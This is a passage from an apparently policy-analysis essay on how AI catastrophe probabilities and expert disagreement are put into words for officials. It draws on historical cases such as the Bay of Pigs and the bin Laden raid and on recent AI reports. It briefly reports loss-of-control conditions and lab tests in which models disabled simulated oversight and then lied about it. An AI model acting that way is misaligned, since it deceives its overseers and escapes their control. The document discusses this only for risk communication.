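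A shared scale would solve only part of this problem. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that current AI assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. If a company replaced "very low" with "below 0.1%", the regulator would know what the company meant but would still have to ask how the company got the number.

### What the law requires companies to state

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious harms. They can give these estimates in words or numbers, as risk scores, tables of probability against severity, or probability distributions. One of the code's examples pairs the probability "unlikely" with a "high" impact, but doesn't define "unlikely". Two companies could therefore both report "unlikely" to the EU's AI Office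 when one means 30% and the other means 1%.

California's SB 53 legally requires large AI developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk. Its only probability threshold is that a risk be "foreseeable and material". The law doesn't require a numerical estimate or prescribe a probability scale.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company makes in good faith and with reasonable grounds. This gives companies a reason to stay vague. It would be hard to show that "very low" was false, because the phrase has no agreed numerical range. A regulator could more easily challenge a claim of "below 0.1%" if the company's own staff had estimated 2%.

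### Rewriting a vague sentence

When the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, presented the 2026 annual review, he warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months, Martin reports. Horne's explanation was that attackers can now discover and exploit old flaws on a far larger scale. In scaled form, the warning might look like this:

"If organizations keep installing security updates at their present pace, it is likely (55–75%) that the NCSC will receive more than 3,000 reports of cyberattacks between September 1, 2026 and August 31, 2027. Our confidence is moderate. AI is exposing many more software flaws, but we have not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them."

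| Part | Original | Rewritten version | What had to be added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "an unprecedented rise" | more than 3,000 reports in a year | a way of counting and a threshold |
| Date | the coming months | August 31, 2027 | a deadline |
| Condition | none | updates continue at the present pace | an assumption about what organizations do |
| Likelihood | "real prospect" | "likely (55–75%)" | a term from the yardstick and its range |
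| Confidence | none | moderate, with a reason | a rating and the evidence behind it |

The threshold of 3,000, the word "likely" and the "moderate" rating are invented for this example, and only the NCSC could replace them with its real views. The reason given for the rating comes from Martin, who reports that experts had not yet observed more exploitation.

The hardest choice in writing a forecast about attacks is what to count. According to Constantin, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant. The number of reports could rise because more companies report attacks, and the total includes attacks that don't involve AI. A forecast about nationally significant incidents would avoid some of these problems, but might need a different likelihood.

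The rewritten version is longer and duller, but Horne's forecast can be checked in September 2027 and could turn out to be wrong. This helps officials, who could use a record of such forecasts to check the agency's calibration.

### Which AI claims suit a scale

The scales work well for claims about cyberattacks, fraud and other harms that happen often enough to count. These claims usually cover the next few years, and their probabilities are mostly large enough for the scales to distinguish. If a judgment proves wrong, the agency can adjust the next one.

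Yardstick terms can also work for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, once someone defines the event. In March 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan referred to "the possibility of very rapid progress" in AI (Parallel Parliament). An adviser could turn this into a forecast that AI will complete a given kind of month-long professional task by the end of 2028, and attach a yardstick term to it.

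The same method is much less useful for Anthropic's "very low, but not completely negligible". Someone would have to set a deadline and decide how to judge whether an AI system's actions had contributed to a catastrophe, which might come years after those actions. Even then, "remote chance" would be the only suitable yardstick term for most low estimates. A company that believes the chance is one in ten thousand would tell a regulator more by writing "about one in 10,000" and giving its reasons than by choosing an approved phrase.

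## Presenting expert disagreement without a consensus figure

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are often too far apart for a single phrase such as "remote chance" to cover. In the study Lohn cites, skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%, and concerned participants put it at 25%. An adviser can average the two figures, pick one, use wording vague enough to cover both, or show the official both.

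### The two international reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly", but gives no numbers. Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. An official can't tell from this how many experts hold each view, or what probability "plausible" stands for.

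According to Bengio and colleagues, humans lose control only if AI systems become able to undermine oversight, tend to use that ability, and operate where they can do harm. Experts disagree about all three conditions. A minister can influence the third, for example by restricting which AI systems may run power grids or move money.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, had a page for dissent, which the 2026 edition does not. The advisory panel included nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, and members who still disagreed with the near-final draft could have their views noted. The page records dissent only from Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe, who found the tone excessively negative and feared that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever they did. Nobody objected there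 to how the report described the likelihood of any risk, although the main text says that experts have no consensus on likelihood. A nearly empty dissent page is therefore poor evidence that experts agree.

The United Nations scientific panel on AI, whose mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, published its preliminary report in July 2026. The panel's 40 members affirm broad agreement with the findings, but none has to endorse every point. The report has no confidence scale, likelihood scale or dissenting notes, so an official can't tell whether all 40 members support a particular sentence or only 25 do.

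The panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who puts the chance at 0.1% and one who puts it at 25% could both sign that statement, just as Kent's colleagues all approved "serious possibility" in 1951. The panel also gives examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as AI's effect on jobs and its use in biological attacks. Because these are only examples, the absence of loss of control from the list doesn't mean the panel is confident about that risk, though an official might read it that way. Elsewhere the panel says that the risk grows as AI systems gain autonomy, but not how large it is.

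The panel presents disagreement much better on economics. It sets low forecasts, in which AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, beside a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also explains that the extreme case assumes AI automates more than about 80% of tasks. The panel could present disagreement about catastrophe the same way in its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

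Officials should not count the two reports as independent opinions. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the UN panel that wrote the second. At least two other panel members were senior advisers on the first report, and the panel cites that report for several of its claims.

### Two averages of 0.1% and 25%

The arithmetic mean is the familiar average. Adding 0.1% and 25% and dividing by two gives about 12.6%.

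The geometric mean of the odds starts by converting each probability into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 25% becomes 0.25/0.75, or about 0.333, and 0.1% becomes 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001. The next step is to multiply the two odds and take the square root, then turn the result back into a probability:

√(0.333 × 0.001) ≈ 0.018, and 0.018 / (1 + 0.018) ≈ 1.8%

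The two averages differ by a factor of seven, although they summarize the same expert views. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, preventing it is worth up to about $126 million using the arithmetic mean and $18 million using the other average.

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the two groups is right but has no idea which, because it treats each group's view as a scenario with a 50% chance. High estimates dominate the result. If the skeptics lowered their figure from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean would fall only from 12.55% to 12.5%.

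The geometric mean of the odds suits someone who thinks both groups are imperfectly estimating the same quantity, and that an expert is as likely to give odds ten times too high as ten times too low. Very low estimates strongly affect this average. If the skeptics said one in a million, it would fall from 1.8% to about 0.06%, and a single expert who said exactly 0% would bring it to zero.

One mathematical advantage of the geometric mean is that it doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of whether to average the experts' estimates before or after they update on new evidence. If a new test result doubles every expert's odds, the geometric mean is 3.5% in either order. The arithmetic mean is 22.3% if the adviser averages first and 20.1% if the experts update first.

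All averages also depend on whom the organizers invite. The table assumes that every expert says either 0.1% or 25%.

| Share of experts who say 25% | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 1.8% | anything from 0.1% to 25% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 16% | 25% |

Nobody knows the true share for AI.

Some organizers give more weight to experts who have proved reliable. In one such procedure, the Cooke method, experts also answer test questions whose answers the organizer already knows, and their scores determine their weight. Willy Aspinall, a risk scientist quoted in *Weighing Scientists*, considers this method the most effective when data are sparse. In 2003 he asked experts how quickly an old British earth dam would fail once it began to leak. Engineers can write test questions about dams because dams have leaked before.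 No AI takeover has happened, so the organizer would have to test experts on something else, such as AI progress, and doing well on those questions is little evidence that an expert can judge the risk of catastrophe.

If an official needs one number for a cost calculation, the adviser can give one as long as they show the weights behind it. The adviser could write, "If you think there is a 30% chance that the concerned group is right, use 7.6%." The official can then replace the 30% with their own estimate.

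### Ways of showing the disagreement

For *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 American climate scientists separately. Each scientist gave a probability distribution for how much the world would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Morgan and Keith printed the 16 distributions side by side instead of combining them. Most overlapped, but one was narrow and close to zero, so readers could see that one scientist was very sure there would be little warming and that the other 15 disagreed.

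Separate interviews also protect unusual opinions. The US government's climate science program noted in a draft report (CCSP, 2008) that people may hold back extreme views in a group. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* says that experts' judgments may give a fuller picture of the uncertainty than models alone, because experts can also allow for flaws they know about in the models.

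If a chart of this kind showed estimates of AI catastrophe on an ordinary axis from 0% to 100%, an expert who says 0.1% and one who says one in a million would appear at the same point. An axis marked "1 in 4", "1 in 1,000" and "1 in a million" would separate them, but it would also make a 25% risk look closer to a 0.1% risk than it is. In the Paris experiment, showing negotiators every model's prediction did not help with the most extreme outcome.

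Advisers can instead describe groups of experts and the reasons for their views, as Bengio and colleagues do. This is easier to read than 16 distributions, and the official learns why people disagree. But it can also make opinion look more divided than it is. Estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament were widely spread, so an official who hears only about two camps will miss the people in between.

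A briefing can also list the questions on which the experts' views depend. The list below is based on the three conditions for losing control and includes evidence from the two international reports.

| Question | What an official can watch |
|---|---|
| Will AI systems be able to escape human control? | The length of the software tasks they can complete alone. Bengio and colleagues wrote that it had doubled every seven months since 2019, and the UN panel later gave four to seven months. |
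| Would they use that ability? | Laboratory tests. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. |
| Would people give them the opportunity? | Which AI systems get access to power grids, cloud computing or payments, and whether competition leads companies to cut back on safeguards. |

The list gives an official something to ask about next year. It may not lead the experts to agree, since the skeptics and the concerned group found no question whose answer would bring their views much closer by 2030.

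US intelligence agencies can record a dissent inside a joint estimate. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, writing in a separate box that the evidence did not make a compelling case. Its view turned out to be closer to the truth. The public version mentioned that "some" specialists thought Iraq's aluminum tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not identify those specialists. A dissent is most useful when it names the dissenter, gives reasons and is close enough to the main judgment to be kept when someone shortens the document.

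A committee can also publish the majority's estimate with statements from members who disagree. In 1980 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the cancer risk from low doses of radiation. Its chair, Edward Radford, thought the estimate too low, and another member, Harald Rossi, thought it too high. The report included statements from both, so readers had a central estimate, an argument for raising it and an argument for lowering it. This format requires a majority willing to sign a number, and neither of the international AI reports has such a majority for the risk of catastrophe.

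### How people react when experts conflict

Suppose one doctor says a treatment has a 25% chance of working, and another, equally trustworthy, says 75%. Now suppose instead that both say the chance is between 25% and 75%. The patient has much the same information in either case, but people react differently to the two.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found in three studies that people generally preferred two sources that agreed on something vague to two that contradicted each other, and that they considered the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that conflict makes people suspect the sources and forces them to disagree with at least one.

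The preference was much weaker for bad outcomes, where people split almost evenly. When a bad outcome was highly probable, people preferred conflicting estimates, perhaps because one of the sources then offered some hope. An AI catastrophe is a bad outcome, so officials may mind conflicting estimates less than patients with a promising treatment would. But Smithson found that conflicting sources lost credibility even when the outcome was bad, so an adviser who presents two camps should expect some officials to trust both less.

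People may mind conflicting estimates less when they can't compare them with a range. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between a certain $5 and a lottery that paid up to $120. For some lotteries, two sources gave different chances of winning, such as 25% and 75%. For others, people saw a range, such as 25–75%. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, which seems to report the same experiment, found that people treated the two kinds of lottery alike when the alternative was the certain $5, but overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting kind when they had to choose between the two. An official normally sees a disagreement in only one format, so showing the conflict may do little harm in practice.

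*Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (Smithson, Priest and colleagues, 2019) found in two studies that people's dislike of conflict between sources was no weaker when the sources disagreed about outcomes than when they disagreed about probabilities.

For *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Laure Cabantous and colleagues asked American insurers to set premiums. Compared with when experts agreed on a range, the insurers tended to charge more for floods and hurricanes when experts gave conflicting probabilities, but less for house fires. If ministers behave like the insurers, visible disagreement about AI catastrophe might make them more willing to pay for protection. That is a guess, because insurers earn money from caution and ministers often don't.

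Each group of experts has its own estimate and thinks the other is badly wrong. It would therefore be inaccurate for an adviser to write that experts put the risk at "0.1–25%", because this suggests that they agree on a range and don't know where in it the answer lies.

### False balance

Giving two views equal space can make experts look evenly divided when they are not. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined climate coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it, though far more climate scientists supported the first view.

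Printing the number of experts on each side helps, but readers may still misjudge how divided the experts are if they also read a comment from each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler showed people how a panel of economists had voted on various questions. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling near-unanimous questions from divided ones than those who saw only the votes.

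Unlike with climate change, no expert consensus on AI risk has been established that false balance could distort. But an official may still infer how experts are divided from the way a report lays out their views. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it isn't. Those numbers reflect what people have published and don't measure how many experts hold each view.

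In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These rough shares show that neither the respondents who gave at least 10% nor those who gave less were a tiny minority, without merging their probabilities into one figure. The adviser should also mention the survey's low response rate.

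### The convenient expert

A minister who sees estimates of 0.1% and 25% can choose whichever one suits their preferred policy. They will remember the lower one if they want to avoid new rules, or the higher one if they want a new agency.

Ministers can also pick the average that suits them, because the two methods give 1.8% and 12.6% and few people will ask which one the adviser used. Showing both groups' estimates at least makes the choice visible. Curry (2015), in *Structured expert judgment*, points out that every expert's view will favor some interests over others, so a decision-maker who relies on one expert can be accused of partiality. A minister who has received both estimates can't plausibly claim to have known of only one.

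Curry also argues that looking for disinterested experts won't resolve the disagreement. Experts have jobs and reputations to protect, and they would disagree even without these interests. An official who excluded both AI company staff and campaigners might get less biased advice, but should not expect a single answer from the remaining experts.

An adviser can make selective quotation harder by putting both numbers and the reasons for them in the same short passage. For example:

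In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance that it causes human extinction or a lasting collapse of civilization by 2100 at about 25%. A group of skeptics put it at about 0.1%. The organizers chose people who disagreed, so the study doesn't show how many experts hold each view. The skeptics doubt that AI could destroy humanity this century, partly because killing everyone is hard. The worried group points out that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction. We don't expect evidence before 2030 to settle the matter.

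### Extremes that consensus wording leaves out

When a committee looks for wording that everyone can accept, it often drops the most extreme possibilities first. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticized the IPCC for this in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). That year the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists could not yet model it well enough to agree on a number.

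The IPCC stated the omission in its text, but a coastal planner who looked only at the numbers would have seen a maximum of 59 centimeters, down from 88 in the previous assessment, and might have concluded that the danger had shrunk. Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that policymakers also need to hear about the extreme possibilities that consensus excludes or plays down. The IPCC's 2021 statement about a rise approaching two meters is an example.

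AI catastrophe is an extreme possibility, so a report on it that left out everything experts disagree about would contain almost nothing. Vague wording such as "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" mentions the possibility without indicating how likely it is. The UN panel could avoid both problems by defining an outcome and a date, privately asking each of its 40 members for a probability, and printing the 40 answers without names beside the text they all accept.

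## Cases in which officials were given a probability

Real cases, unlike experiments, have no comparison group that received different wording, so nobody knows what the official would have done with another version. Case records can still show how a probability changes as advisers, colleagues and journalists repeat it. The two best-documented cases come from national security, where historians have papers and interviews. Most of what we know about the AI cases comes from news reports.

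### Kennedy and the "fair chance"

In early 1961 the CIA was preparing to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate the plan. On February 3 their *Military Evaluation of the Cuban Plan* concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

The same document gave many reasons for doubt. The exiles had no training in landing from the sea, the supply arrangements were "marginal at best", and the Chiefs had only second- and third-hand reports of how well the exiles could fight. The Chiefs were favorable about the landing, but wrote that ultimate success would require a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. "Fair chance" therefore combined several estimates, each conditional on the one before. For example, a 75% chance of a successful landing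 and a 40% chance of an uprising if the landing succeeded would give 30% overall. A reader who remembered only the favorable view of the landing could easily apply it to the whole plan.

David Gray, the general who wrote the Joint Chiefs' evaluation of the Bay of Pigs plan, said the Chiefs had in mind about a 30% chance of success when they called it a "fair chance". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) reports that Gray intended "fair" as a warning, like a grade of C on a test. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said he had understood it that way. David Shoup, the Marine Corps chief and one of the Joint Chiefs, said the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted "fair chance" in their briefing papers, and President Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. After the invasion failed in April 1961, he complained to an aide that they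 "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work".

The wording is certain because the memorandum survives. The 30% is less certain, since Gray gave that figure to a historian about fifteen years later and regretted not having insisted on numbers at the time. McNamara and Shoup explained their readings only after the failure, when both had reputations to protect. Kennedy had also moved the landing from the site the Chiefs assessed in February to the Bay of Pigs, so their phrase did not strictly apply to the invasion that took place.

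Telling officials "30%" might not have stopped the invasion. McNamara said he knew the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work, but still believed it was the best opportunity the United States would get to remove Castro. If his account is true, at least one senior official understood the probability and still thought the plan worth trying.

Kennedy's government had a secret paper of March 16, 1961, *Anti-Castro Resistance in Cuba*, which estimated that 25% of Cubans would actively support an invasion force if it secured a foothold. The estimate was a share of the population, not the probability of the uprising that the Chiefs had said the plan depended on.

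### Obama and the conflicting percentages

Fifty years later, President Obama was given numerical probabilities and found them no more helpful. In spring 2011, US intelligence agencies suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had clear evidence linking the site to al-Qaeda and knew that a tall man lived there and never left, but they couldn't identify him. Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that the man was bin Laden.

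The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said about 60%, and several others said 70 or 80%. The lowest answers, 30 to 40%, came from groups assigned to argue the skeptical case, which Friedman calls "red teams", so their figures may have partly reflected the assignment. An official who receives a very low or very high estimate of AI risk should ask whether the person believes it or was asked to argue for it.

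Obama reportedly said that the discussion had provided "not more certainty but more confusion". He later told an interviewer that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty". James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, recalled in 2018 that he had not found the percentages particularly meaningful, because they were all subjective judgments.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that Obama concluded the odds were about even, and they argue that he could have combined the answers better. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two urns. In one urn 40% of the marbles are red and in the other 80%, but you can't tell which is which. Your chance of winning is 60%, the average. If Obama had given equal weight to 95%, 80%, 60% and 35%, he would have arrived at about 68%. By settling on 50%, he either gave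 the skeptics extra weight or treated the disagreement as a reason to choose the middle of the scale.

But Obama may not have meant 50% literally. A week after the raid, he told a television interviewer that it had been "a 55-45 situation" and that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there, according to WUSF (2014). *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes the view that he had calculated even odds. People in experiments also sometimes answer 50% when they mean they don't know.

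No public transcript of the meetings exists. The published accounts, which rely mostly on journalists' interviews and Morell's memoir, disagree on details. Friedman and Zeckhauser place the key discussion in March, while Friedman's later book places it in April, and some accounts give the team leader's estimate as 90% instead of 95%.

Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. This doesn't show that the 95% estimate was the best one, because events with a 40% chance also happen often. If the raid was worth the risk at both 50% and 80%, settling the disagreement would not have changed the decision. When an official hears estimates of 0.1% and 25% for an AI catastrophe, settling the disagreement usually would change the decision, because many policies are justified at 25% but not at 0.1%.

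Friedman and Zeckhauser also recommend telling the decision-maker how much an estimate might change if the agencies gathered more information. Obama had to choose between acting immediately and waiting, and he could not judge from a spread of percentages what he would gain by waiting.

### The Gladstone report

In November 2022 the US State Department commissioned a report on the dangers of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gives technical briefings to government employees. TIME reported that the contract was worth $250,000. The company asked staff at leading AI laboratories for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, according to Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*.

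Those are very high figures for a single year. If the same chance applied every year, 4% would mean about an 18% chance over five years, and 20% would mean about 67%. But "global and irreversible effects" need not mean mass death. If thieves stole a powerful AI model and copies spread around the world, the effects would arguably qualify even if nobody died. Nobody could tell at the end of 2024 who had been right, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen.

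The Gladstone report called the estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias. One likely source is who took part. Jeremie Harris, the company's chief executive, told TIME that the project had served as a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe. Such researchers would probably give higher figures than their colleagues.

A busy official would have read either the executive summary of *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) or the headline of Egan's article about it. The summary describes the timescale and degree of risk as "highly uncertain" and omits the staff's percentages. The headline uses "extinction-level", a phrase the report applied to the worst case. Neither mentions that some laboratory staff saw a 4% chance, in the coming months, of something less clearly defined than extinction.

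The State Department told CNN that the report did not represent the government's views. A White House spokesperson pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass legislation. In Egan's account, neither response addressed the figures. There seems to be no public record of an official using them in a decision.

### Questions and answers in Congress

Senators have heard about the risk of human extinction from AI since at least 2023. At a hearing that July, Senator Richard Blumenthal said the word he kept hearing from the public about AI was "scary". He praised the witnesses for their "objective, fact-based views" of dangers that included "potentially even human extinction", according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*. The word "potentially" doesn't indicate how likely the witnesses thought extinction was.

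In a Senate session dated May 1, 2026, members cited Geoffrey Hinton's public estimates and asked witnesses about them (Citizen Portal). Citizen Portal's *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that one witness, asked whether experts such as Hinton were exaggerating the risk of extinction, said no and put the risk that "we basically end civilization" at "a lot higher than 20%". The witness was asked about extinction but gave a figure for the end of civilization, which many people could survive, so it would be inaccurate to quote "more than 20%" as the witness's estimate of extinction risk.

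The record of this session is poor. Both accounts are AI-generated summaries, and according to one, the transcript gives the same witness two different names. Anyone who wants to quote the exchange should check the video. Other discussions have no public record. The Senate held a forum on "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" in December 2023, for which Omaar (2023) submitted a written statement, but senators met the participants in private. Bernie Sanders's briefing in September 2026 was also private, and Stan thought an hour's discussion was more likely to influence the questions at later hearings than to produce a bill.

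### Responses to "more than 10%"

The AI probability that has drawn the most public responses from officials is Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. He posted it on X in September 2026, and most officials probably saw it there or in the news. The quotations below come from Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), Solender, Common Dreams, The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) and Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026).

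| Official | Response to the warnings from Anthropic researchers |
|---|---|
| Senator Mark Kelly | Washington must "wake up and take this seriously" |
| Representative Anna Paulina Luna | Congress should hold a special session on AI |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | AI's builders admit it "could threaten the future of humanity", so Congress should ban superintelligence |
| Representative Nathaniel Moran | "we need AI to flourish", with prudent policymaking to reduce its risks |
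| Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief | the warnings express a fear of data centers and of change |
| President Trump | he isn't worried about extinction, and his priority is to stay ahead of China |

None of these responses repeats the 10%. Sanders said "could" instead, which would be just as accurate if the builders had said 0.1%. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that Trump later blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said wouldn't happen. Hubinger's figure left up to a 90% chance that everyone would survive the decade, so someone could accept his estimate and still think extinction probably won't happen.

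The number's effect is also impossible to separate from the effects of other events. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation post, and AI agents had recently broken into the platform Hugging Face, which prompted Senator Josh Hawley to demand details from OpenAI. Some officials had already taken positions. Representative Greg Casar cited the warnings as a reason to pass a ban on superintelligence, but he had joined Sanders in proposing one the week before. Michael dismissed the warnings while the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

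Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that researchers can use a figure like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while the public hears a safety alarm, as it would if an aircraft maker's head of safety announced a one-in-ten chance of disaster. This is a journalist's interpretation, but it fits Hinton's description of such estimates as "just making a wild guess", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes beside his figure of 10 to 20%. An official who hears the number without that remark will probably think it is better supported than Hinton thinks it is.

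Journalists can also make a figure sound smaller. In a television report carried by OPB, Amrith Ramkumar told viewers that the researchers were "not saying it's a high probability necessarily", but that it was "on the table", a phrase that could describe a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-a-million chance.

In October, Bill Gates warned that AI could lead to "a billion deaths". Some senators called this fearmongering and others demanded regulation, according to Fox News' *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates’ ‘fearmongering’ AI warning* (2026). Gates gave the size of the harm but not its probability, and the senators divided over his warning much as officials had over Hubinger's figure. It is unknown whether they would have divided differently over "a 1% chance of a billion deaths".

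### From "no scientific guarantees" to "catastrophic harm"

The United Nations scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report on July 1, 2026. One of its warnings was about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Within a week, a much broader claim had been attributed to the report.

| Where it appeared | What could not be guaranteed, or could happen |
|---|---|
| The panel's report, as summarized by the UN's news service | "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents won't violate instructions |
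| A statement by the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio | science can't guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users |
| First sentence of a news article | the report concluded that no one can guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm |
| Headline of the same article | AI "could cause 'catastrophic harm'" |

The first two statements are in UN News' *‘The science is here’*, and the last two are in Shein (2026), *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. An agent that violates an instruction might delete the wrong file. The panel's summary adds that evidence of such cases is accumulating, so the probability that an agent will violate an instruction is already close to 100%. Catastrophe is far less likely. The headline's reference to catastrophe has some basis, since the panel wrote elsewhere that poorly managed AI "may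 lead to catastrophic outcomes", but Shein's article presents Bengio's sentence about guarantees as the panel's own finding.

"Cannot guarantee" also doesn't indicate how likely an event is. It applies both to a plane landing safely, which is very likely, and to a dying patient recovering before morning, which is very unlikely. "Cannot rule out" sounds similar, but it has had a definition in US intelligence reports. Marchio reproduces a text box explaining that analysts use it for an unlikely or remote event with consequences serious enough to mention. If someone shortened Bengio's remark to "scientists can't rule out catastrophe", an official who knew that definition would think the panel had judged catastrophe unlikely, which Bengio had not said.

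The panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, called the risks to societies, security and the human species "too high", without saying how likely they were. At the launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)), but he gave no likelihood either. A government would have needed other sources to decide how much to spend and on which danger first.

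### Two British statements

The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, attached likelihoods and time frames to its judgments in its February 2024 report on large language models. It considered a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain "not likely" within three years, though it could not rule one out. It thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialize within three years and highly likely not to within a decade.

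The committee wanted to calm fears of extinction, which it considered exaggerated. But on the government's Probability Yardstick, "highly likely" means about 80 to 90%, which leaves a 10 to 20% chance of an existential disaster by 2034, about as high as Hubinger's figure. The committee almost certainly had a much smaller chance in mind, and could have avoided the problem by stating the probability of the disaster itself, such as "below 1%".

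On November 30, 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His warning was about what AI can do and did not forecast a catastrophe. "Could be near" gives no probability or date, so nobody will be able to show that he was wrong, whereas the committee's three-year judgments can be checked in February 2027.

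Burnham's advisers could have found a more precise forecast of something similar. Two months earlier, US senators had heard Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. A prime minister who quoted that figure would have had to explain why he trusted one forecaster's guess. But other governments could have said whether they thought 50% was too high and whether they would still want an agreement if the chance were 10%.

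## The dispute over giving a point estimate for catastrophe

Some critics think officials should not receive a probability of AI catastrophe, however carefully an adviser words it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should not base policy on any existing estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. In their view, nobody has produced an estimate that a government could justify to someone who doubts it. They accept such forecasts as research and do not object in principle to giving probabilities for one-off events.

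A forecaster who wants to convince a skeptic can count similar past events (induction), calculate from a theory (deduction), or ask the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

### Induction and deduction

Car insurers predict accidents from the records of similar drivers. Their estimates might differ by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, but they can tolerate that. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

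Defenders of forecasting reply that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that, on one view, every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the group it belongs to. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed likely to do so in 2015, but forecasters could compare a Greek exit with other failed negotiations or forced currency changes. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but answer that human extinction caused by AI is much further from any precedent than a Greek exit was.

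Numbers can be useful even when the precedents are poor. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. In late January, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", one of the phrases Sherman Kent had wanted analysts to avoid. A reader could tell from the percentages, but not from the phrase, that the danger was growing. However, those forecasters had troop movements to watch and learned the answer within weeks.

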